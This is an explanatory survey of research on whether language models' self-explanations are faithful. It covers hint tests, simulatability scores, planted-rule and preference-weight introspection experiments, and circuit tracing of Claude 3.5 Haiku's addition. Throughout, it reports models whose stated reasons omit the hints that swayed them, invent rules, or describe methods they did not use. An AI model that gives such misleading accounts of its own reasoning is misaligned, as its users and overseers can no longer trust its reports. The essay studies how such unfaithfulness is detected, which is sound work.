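With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and task. So the hint changed the argument, which changed the answer, even though the chain never mentioned the professor. The explanation may describe the last step correctly and omit what led to it, as in the defence of the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings. But the direct effect was often about as large, and the chain doesn't account for it. A reader might also mistake the chain for an independent assessment, when the model would have argued for another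 answer if the professor had preferred it.

Their remaining argument is that models might mention the hint if they had more chances to do so. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is now the number of those that mention the hint. With the professor hint, the probability for gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, but it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

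A difference in how often models mention each hint could produce the same pattern. If each response has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 89 per cent. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance, it is only 8 per cent. In any case, a user normally sees one response. The model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. When the researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on responses without any of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

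The experiments show that a missing hint doesn't prove the stated reasons false. The omission still matters, because these tests select hints that changed the answer. The stated reasons may also have been necessary, as the insult was for the borderline comment, or they may have made no difference. To find out, the stated reasons themselves must be tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that when an explanation omits a hint, the computation that wrote the explanation may never have used the hint, or may have used it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

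### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues avoid hints altogether and measure simulatability instead. One of their tasks asks a model whether a patient has heart disease, based on a short description. The test then works as follows:

1. The model gives an answer and explains it.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient.
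3. The predictor sees the explanation and predicts again.
4. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, then

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 30 per cent. If accuracy starts at 95 per cent, a gain of 1.5 points gives the same score. A score of 100 per cent means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they lowered accuracy.

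The result depends on which similar inputs the researchers choose. Inserting words at random often produces strange sentences, and automatically edited medical records can describe patients who could not exist. Mayne and colleagues instead paired real entries, using 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. In most pairs, the entries differed in no more than two features, such as age and type of chest pain. The datasets covered three medical conditions, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

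They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent). Larger models in the Qwen 3 family did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The type of question mattered more, with an average NSG of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas.

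An explanation could help the predictor just by describing a sensible way to reach the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
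| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than those from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, which other researchers have tested by intervening on activations. Some models may have had an advantage because they could draw on their chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce separate ones, also did better with their own explanations. The paper's summary mentions another possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

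The advantage is small, however. Explanations by other models scored 88 to 95 per cent as high, although at best they were true of a different model. An explanation can therefore provide most of the improvement in prediction without drawing on the workings of the model it describes.

Explanations can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Among the ten models for which the paper gives figures, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Sex is easy to name, so a lack of words did not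 cause this failure.

The results were different for the income and breast cancer data. When models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty putting their reasoning about relevant concepts into words, and were not concealing social bias. The problem may be an overlong description, though the study didn't test for this. "Education" is an ordinary word, but stating how a model combines it with age and working hours may take many words. A feature's importance doesn't explain the pattern. For breast cancer, the degree of malignancy was the most influential feature, but changing it did not make misleading explanations more common.

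Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers. Qwen3-32B sometimes answers the same question differently, so even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. The actual score was 35.6, so randomness accounts for about a third of the distance to 100. For gemma-3-27B it accounts for about a seventh. The rest could come from poor explanations or from predictors that used them poorly.

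The predictors in this study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked people to make the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive too.

### Explanations tested as rules and as edits

An explanation such as "because it insults another user" suggests that the model would treat other insulting comments the same way. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath test this in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*. They ask a model to explain an output, then to write other inputs that could have had the same explanation. If the model's outputs for the new inputs differ from the original output, the explanation was not sufficient.

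This can expose an unnamed feature. The one-line moderation model, for example, flags an insulting comment only when $u$ is above 0.375. If $u$ is spread evenly among the new comments, the model will flag just 62.5 per cent of them, which shows that the insult alone did not determine the judgement.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were insufficient even though the models wrote the test inputs themselves. Larger and more capable models did no better. The researchers also found that a model's activations contain information about whether its explanation is sufficient, even when the text gives no sign of a problem.

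They also prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the output is the same for every input that fits the explanation. If the moderation model happened to write only insults with a high $u$, it would flag them all, and the explanation "because it insults another user" would pass the test.

A model can also explain a judgement by changing the input, without giving a reason in words. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own answer would change, then ran the models on the edited text. If the moderation model deleted the insult from the strong comment, the flag would remain, and the experimenter could tell that the edit had failed without knowing about $u$. A successful edit might lower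 $u$ through several small changes in wording, which would show the writer how to avoid the flag, although nobody could describe what the changes had in common.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In one condition, the models had to identify the main reason for their answer and then edit the text accordingly. Their edits became smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but they were not consistently more successful, and in many cases they changed the answer less often. The models may have named reasons that were not behind their answers, or smaller edits may simply be less likely to change an answer.

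### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

The correlational test can also be used to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a random word or a user's opinion into a question. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Half of the insertions in their data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would be rewarded only half the time.

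For comparison, models were also trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Models with about 8 billion parameters learned to do this fairly well, but still failed to mention the influential insertions in their explanations. They often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision. So a model may be able to detect an influence when asked about it by name and still omit it from an open explanation.

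Rewarding the models for mentioning influential insertions changed their explanations. For random words, the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for user opinions, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so these need confirmation. The improvement carried over to new datasets but only weakly to new kinds of insertion. One model trained on random words scored 0.18 on user opinions. The other showed no such transfer, and neither did models trained on opinions and tested on random words.

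The training data recorded what had influenced the model before training. If training also changed how the model reached its answers, the reward might have favoured explanations that fit the model as it was before training. Cheah and colleagues say this could account for part of the measured improvement. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reassurance. In another experiment with fixed training data, a trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the behaviour recorded in that data.

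The model is rewarded only if a program finds the inserted word in its explanation, so the reward can encourage it to report influences that the researchers have already put into words. Since transfer was weak even between two kinds of influence that can be named, there is little reason yet to expect transfer to features that can't.

### Objections to testing self-explanations this way

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuited to self-explanations. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. Models may also ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. For instance, they may still predict a film review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed.

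Experimenters can deal with much of this. They can repeat runs to measure how often an answer changes by chance, as in the Qwen3-32B measurement, and make harmless edits to measure how often any small change has an effect. The point about ignored input mainly concerns tests that delete words. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if the prediction stays the same after the deletion, this can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words. A hint test instead adds something to the input and considers only cases where the answer changed.

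They also hold, following Sarkar, that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. The comparison with other models' explanations makes it harder to deny such access outright, though the advantage was small. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether explanations help people make decisions, for example by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they think it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

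### Features that the experimenter cannot name

A more basic limit of mention tests is that the experimenter has to know what to change and what to look for in the explanation. The unnamed feature $u$ has no word or phrase that the experimenter could insert or search for. Nguyen and colleagues note more generally that targeted tests detect failures only for features chosen in advance. A model could pass every hint test and still base most of its judgements on features that nobody thought to test.

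An edit may also change $u$ by accident, and a false explanation can then pass the test. Suppose a comment contains no insult and has a $u$ of 0.5, for a score of 0.40. Adding the word "honestly" raises $u$ to 0.7 and the score to 0.56, so the model flags the comment. If the model explains that "honestly" makes the comment sound hostile, the explanation passes because it mentions the word that changed the result. But hostility did not affect the score, and any other word that raised $u$ by the same amount would also have led to the flag. If the model instead said that the phrasing had changed in some way it could not name, its explanation would be closer to the truth but would fail because it did not mention the word.

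Simulatability tests can be run without naming the feature. An observer who predicts from the explanation that the moderation model will flag exactly the comments with insults will get some wrong. Those errors may mean that the explanation leaves something out, but they could also occur because the model answers partly at random or because the observer misapplied a good explanation. Repeated runs can measure the randomness, and better observers can make fewer mistakes. The remaining errors could still come from a feature the model can't put into words or from an ordinary one it failed to mention.

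A false explanation can also score well. For example, "because of the sarcastic tone" would score well if sarcasm usually accompanied a high $u$. Mayne and colleagues use real data, which avoids absurd inputs but preserves such correlations, so the cases that would expose the mistake may be rare. To separate sarcasm from $u$, researchers need to identify $u$ independently of the explanation. They can do this by training a model to follow a rule they have chosen, but then they will usually have a description of the rule before the experiment begins.

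## Models trained on a known rule and then asked to state it

Suppose researchers train the moderation model to flag a comment if and only if it contains a digit. The training data include comments and labels but not the rule itself. The researchers can then ask the model what makes it flag a comment and check its answer against the rule they chose. The correct answer is "It contains a number", so "It insults another user" would be wrong even for a rude comment.

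Comparing the model's stated rule with the one it was trained on means little unless the model really follows the trained rule. If it flags comments containing a 2 or a 7 but ignores other digits, then "it contains a number" is not quite an accurate account of its judgements. The researchers also need to know how often the model would have stated the rule before training, because a lucky guess can have the same wording as a faithful report.

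### Simple rules about five words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, with 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" and "contains a digit". The model labels each input, a string of five words or numbers, as true or false.

Sherburn and colleagues altered the inputs in 15 ways to check that a model follows the rule. If the rule is "contains the word 'paris'", for example, they might change "paris" to "parisian". Other alterations misspell the key word, translate it or move it. A model that still gives the right labels is probably not using a similar rule instead, but it could be. If the rule is "contains 'lizard'", the model might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is invented and never comes up. The researchers therefore count an explanation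 as faithful if it accurately describes the model's labels across a wide range of inputs. This is a looser standard than requiring it to accurately describe the process inside the model.

In one version of the test, the models learned each rule from labelled examples in the prompt. The results are averages over the three rules each model applied best.

| Model | Correct labels, ordinary inputs | Correct labels, altered inputs | Picked the right rule out of two | Stated the rule in its own words |
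|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (13 billion) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-4's score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The examples were in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them as any other reader would. The researchers found that 16 examples were enough for a person to identify even the most complex rule.

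They also fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a narrower set of examples. It learned to label both ordinary and altered inputs with over 90 per cent accuracy for ten rules. When asked to state those rules, it got none right in 200 tests. Training it on correct explanations of the other rules barely helped. It still never stated seven of the ten correctly, and it scored above 15 per cent on only one. It did better when choosing between two explanations, and after training it beat chance on nine rules.

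Some of these failures may come from what GPT-3 learned rather than from an inability to explain itself. When the researchers left one alteration, Markdown styling, out of the training data, accuracy on inputs with that styling exceeded 90 per cent for only three of the ten rules. GPT-3 may have learned something close to each rule that could not be stated as simply. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the same possibility about later models, which might classify objects correctly using "complex, ineffable functions" and no logical rule. It adds that a model might use a logical rule without being able to state it, like the people in Reber's experiments.

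### Sorting, table lookup, a grid game and chess

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work by June 2023. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on tasks that take several steps. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. There were four tasks:

- **Sorting.** Put four to eight whole numbers in increasing order.
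- **Subtracted table lookup.** Find the colour that goes with a pair of Greek letters, using two tables in the prompt.
- **Hot Square Capture.** Choose a move in an invented game on a four-by-four grid. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time and can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.
- **Chess.** Give the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

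The table task is the most informative. In an example with invented numbers, the first table gives α the number 17, β the number 5 and γ the number 9. The second table makes 8 blue, 12 red and 22 yellow. Asked about α and β, the model has to:

1. Look up α and β in the first table, which gives 17 and 5.
2. Subtract the smaller number from the larger, which gives 12.
3. Look up 12 in the second table, which gives red.

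The prompt never mentions subtraction, so the model has to learn that step from examples. It can't memorise that α and β make red, because every example has new tables. It can't skip the subtraction, because the difference between 17 and 5 determines which row of the second table to use. If it added the numbers, it would answer yellow. A network could find 12 differently, for instance by searching for the number that makes 17 when added to 5, but any correct account would have to include how the two numbers combine. An explanation such as "I looked up the symbols and then the colour" leaves out the step the model had to learn.

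Ryd tested the explanations by asking the model to justify its answer in a follow-up question and, except in chess, by asking it to explain the rules of the task in a separate conversation. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the rules and marked the replies.

Both models got better at all four tasks during training, but their explanations of the grid game and chess did not improve to match. The models typically made up reasons, such as a rule that a move is valid if the square between two pieces is hot. On sorting, both models could usually justify the order and state the rule, but they sometimes described it as alphabetical. Ryd concludes that models trained to answer at once can't give a correct reason for what they do, with sorting as a partial exception.

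The four tasks don't support this conclusion equally well. In chess, the judge can check whether an explanation is true of the board, but nobody trained the model to pick its moves by a known method. The grid game has only 480 positions, so a model could have memorised good moves for many of them and had no rule to report. The table task avoids both problems, and Ryd also tested it on tables unlike those used in training.

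Ryd trained both models on the grid game again, this time with reinforcement learning, to test whether a model explains a task better when it learns by reasoning in words. The models could write freely before answering, but were rewarded only for good moves, not for describing the game accurately. Both learned to play, but what they wrote was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama began to give false rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules, even as it chose good moves.

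### Rules that a model could have guessed

Ryd also tried a version of the table task in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model stated this rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but Ryd found that it had guessed the rule about as often before training. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it could report what it had learned. Addition is an obvious guess for a rule about two numbers, just as increasing order is for a rule about sorting a list.

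Studies should therefore report the gain over the untrained model. If a model states a rule correctly in 38 per cent of attempts before training and 40 per cent after, training may have added only two percentage points, and most of the correct statements would have occurred without it. Ryd's sorting result has the same problem, because the model could have guessed the sorting rule and already had the sorted list available when it justified an answer.

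Even when a model correctly guesses the rule it learned, the user has no reason to trust its explanation, because the model would have given the same one if it had learned to subtract.

### Weights that a model can't guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the guessing problem by planting random preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each of whom chose between a different kind of thing. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and the condos differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. The researchers drew a weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 at random for each attribute, and scored each option as

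$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ on a common scale. The character always chooses the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 80 for natural light, and the two condos differ only in these attributes. Condo A has values of 0.9 and 0.5, so it scores −54 + 40 = −14. Condo B has values of 0.2 and 0.3, so it scores −12 + 24 = 12. Macbeth therefore chooses condo B, which is darker and has lower ceilings, a choice few people would predict.

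The models saw 50 choices for each character, but no weights. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Each model made 50 new choices for each character. From these, the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using.
2. In separate conversations, the model reported how heavily it would weigh each attribute, without announcing a choice. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character.
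3. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.
4. They asked the original models, which had not learned the preferences, for the same reports.

The results are correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights planted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
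| Weights used and original model's report | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. Some of the unexplained variation may come from error in the estimated weights, since 50 choices do not determine five weights exactly.

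Training on reports also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper did not test whether the improvement extends beyond choices of this kind. (Training models to explain their own internal computations, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), is a separate approach.)

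### Whether accurate weights show privileged access

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, though their paper, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mainly examines other tests of introspection. They point out, however, that anyone who can observe the model's choices can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did, so the model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation. They also cite a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that needs no more computation.

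The objection seems right about privileged access. The experiment compares the model's reports with an outside observer's estimates, so it could not have shown that the model did better than that observer. But a report can be faithful without privileged access. If Macbeth's choices were based on a weight of −60 for ceiling height, a report of −60 is true of them, even if someone else could have worked it out.

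It is also unclear how the models arrive at their reports. Fine-tuning may have stored a separate fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this. The same doubt applies to earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to take risky options and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that this result requires privileged access, but the training might have taught the models the self-description as a side effect. A stored fact could become false if further training changed the model's choices but not the fact.

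In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a common source of models' choices and their reports about them. They made 32 pairs of models, training both models in a pair on the same character. Both chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same stored preferences as the choices, although much of what the two tasks rely on may not be shared.

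### Why some models could report and others could not

Model size may explain why one of the two main studies found that models could report numerical weights, while the other found that they couldn't report procedures with several steps. Ryd's models were small, and small models fail at reporting weights too. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the weight experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned the choices about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the planted weights and the ones they used. Only the 32-billion model began to report the weights it was using. In the 4-billion and 8-billion models, the reports were negatively correlated with the weights by the end. Llama 3.1 8B might therefore have failed at Plunkett's task as well, and none of these studies gave GPT-4o the subtraction task.

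Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-3 was far larger than any of the Qwen models and failed at much simpler rules, though it had no general training in following instructions. The length of training also matters. In another run of the 32-billion-parameter model, an early saved version chose well (0.82) but reported poorly (0.25). A later one chose somewhat better (0.92) and reported much better (0.83), although the researchers never trained it on reports.

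Atkinson and colleagues think the difference may lie in where the model stores its preferences. When they removed the newly trained parts one layer at a time, the removals affected the later version five or six layers earlier than the early one, which suggests its preferences were stored nearer the input. Earlier layers can't use information that first appears in a later one, except through the words the model has already written. If the model puts things into words in its middle layers, a preference stored after them will affect the choice but not the report. To test this, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were markedly better than when they trained all 40.

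Narrow training can also damage a model's ability to explain anything. Ryd's sorting models did notably worse when asked to insert a new number into a sorted list, so they may have learned something narrower than sorting. The longer training on chess made explanations less coherent in general, and without ordinary conversations in the training data, the models could no longer explain their moves at all. In such cases, a wrong explanation may be better evidence of this damage than of poor self-knowledge.

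Training a model to follow a rule can suppress the words it needs to state that rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. After training, the model left all five out of about 90 per cent of dishes, up from 4 per cent. But when asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named on average 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, down from 0.48 before any training. It also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a chef would use. The reinforcement learning penalised the word "garlic" wherever it appeared, and the model needs that word to report that it avoids garlic.

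Agarwal argues that the model still has access to its constraints, because its statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. But in the recipes behind this figure, the model left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time. A model that had learned to avoid garlic would have left it out more often, so the figure is weak evidence about the trained models.

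Even so, simple tendencies may be easier to report than procedures. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a model's weights could make it describe a newly learned behaviour. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations reproduced nearly all of the change in behaviour. A fixed addition can push a model towards risk in any conversation, and the same push could affect how the model describes itself. But it couldn't carry out the subtraction task, where the numbers change every time. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the effect also weakens when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. Plunkett's preferences don't fit this account well, because the models could report the preference weights even though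 each set applies to only one character.

A commenter on Ryd's post offers a related explanation. A model may learn to make risky choices as a trait of the character it plays, because risk-takers are a familiar type of person. Hardly anyone converts Greek letters to numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn that rule as a habit its character doesn't know about. No one has tested this directly.

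How the question is asked may matter as much as the form of the rule. Plunkett's prompt named the five attributes, so the model only had to supply numbers, and scoring by correlation gave credit for roughly right answers. Ryd asked open questions, so the model had to name the parts of the rule itself. GPT-3 likewise did better when it could choose between two explanations, and Cheah and colleagues' models could report whether an inserted word had changed their answer but did not mention it in open explanations. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask Ryd's models whether they add, subtract or multiply the two numbers, and check the answers against those the models gave before training.

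### What planted rules leave untested

Every rule in these experiments can be stated briefly in English. "Subtract the smaller number from the larger" uses only concepts that both the model and its reader have, yet models that follow this rule fail to state it. So having words for a rule is not enough for a faithful self-explanation. In these failures, the model has the concept but leaves it out of its explanation, and Atkinson's experiments suggest that different training can sometimes correct this. Small models may also need to learn how to explain themselves. Without such training, those in *Introspective Coupling* gave the correct explanation only 14 to 18 per cent of the time, even with examples to follow. All the models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

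The experiments provide much less evidence about features for which people have no concept. A model that reports subtraction perfectly might still be unable to describe the unnamed feature $u$, though one that can't report subtraction would probably do no better with $u$. Researchers could train a model to use a nameless feature, for example by labelling comments according to some arbitrary pattern in another network's activations. They would then know which pattern was right but have no description in words to check the model's explanation against.

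Researchers could instead grade an explanation by whether someone else can use it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,200 concepts in a similar way. One model labelled texts according to a description, a second model saw only the texts and labels and wrote a description of its own, and the researchers checked whether the two descriptions gave the same labels on new texts. The labels agreed well for concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Agreement on others, such as a story's coherent worldbuilding, improved with model size. For a third set, such as "comic voice", the improvement levelled off, and examples helped little.

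Planted rules mostly resemble the joke with a surprise ending, so they test models on the kind of concept that is easiest to pass on. Even "comic voice" has a name, and people agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of the concepts that models struggled to pass on. The limit may therefore lie in the models rather than in language. The same test would work for $u$, because the feature doesn't need a name.

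## Comparing the stated method with the traced computation

Researchers who plant a rule in a model know in advance what a correct explanation would contain, but with an ordinary model they must work out how it reached an answer before they can check its explanation. In the best-known comparison of this kind, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1, which did not match the traced computation.

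### Two paths to 95

The model gave its answer at once, without written working. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Features at each number register its last digit and its approximate size.
2. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at a sum of about 92.
3. Another path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at a sum that ends in 5.
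4. Later features combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be fairly rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. (A further path of middling precision also contributes.)

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers adds its own amount to that sum. Let $g(x)$ be the amount from the first number and $h(y)$ the amount from the second, with the threshold already subtracted. Then

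$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)]=[g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)]$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left would be positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't compute the sum from the digits in one step, and it uses features for particular pairs of digits as an intermediate step.

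### How researchers draw and check the graph

Ameisen and colleagues present these steps as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which on the way to one output. Since single neurons are hard to label, the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which has to imitate their outputs using only a few active features at a time:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

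Here $x^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of the substitute's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is its approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The imitation is imperfect. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best substitute produced the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the substitute missed at each layer and hold the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match doesn't show that the substitute works the way the original does.

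With these corrections in place, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier ones. Each arrow in the graph represents one contribution, which equals the earlier feature's strength times a weight. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

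To test the graph, the researchers reversed the strength of one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded the effect on the other features and the answer. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the rough sizes disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit. The exact answers are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

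Any correct method gives 98 for 39 + 59, so the answer itself is not evidence against carrying. The estimate is evidence against the school method, because a person who adds column by column doesn't need to estimate. Šekrst and Geld note that a graph of this kind explains, in the first instance, the substitute model. They accept that interventions on the original model reduce this problem, since predictions from a misleading substitute would tend to fail. But the features that the researchers manipulate still come from the substitute.

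The evidence that the model makes an estimate is also stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may introduce artefacts. Studies of other models have found signs of carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites attention components that pass carries along in a 7-billion-parameter model. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that activations for the same digit separate according to the carry from the column to the right. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues traced off-by-one errors in long sums to noise in a hidden carry signal.

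### Many small rules, or numbers on a set of dials

Two earlier accounts of arithmetic in language models seem to disagree. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most correct answers. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For instance, one responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Each rule adds a little support, and the right answer usually gets the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

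Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models represent a number $a$ as a point on a generalised helix:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

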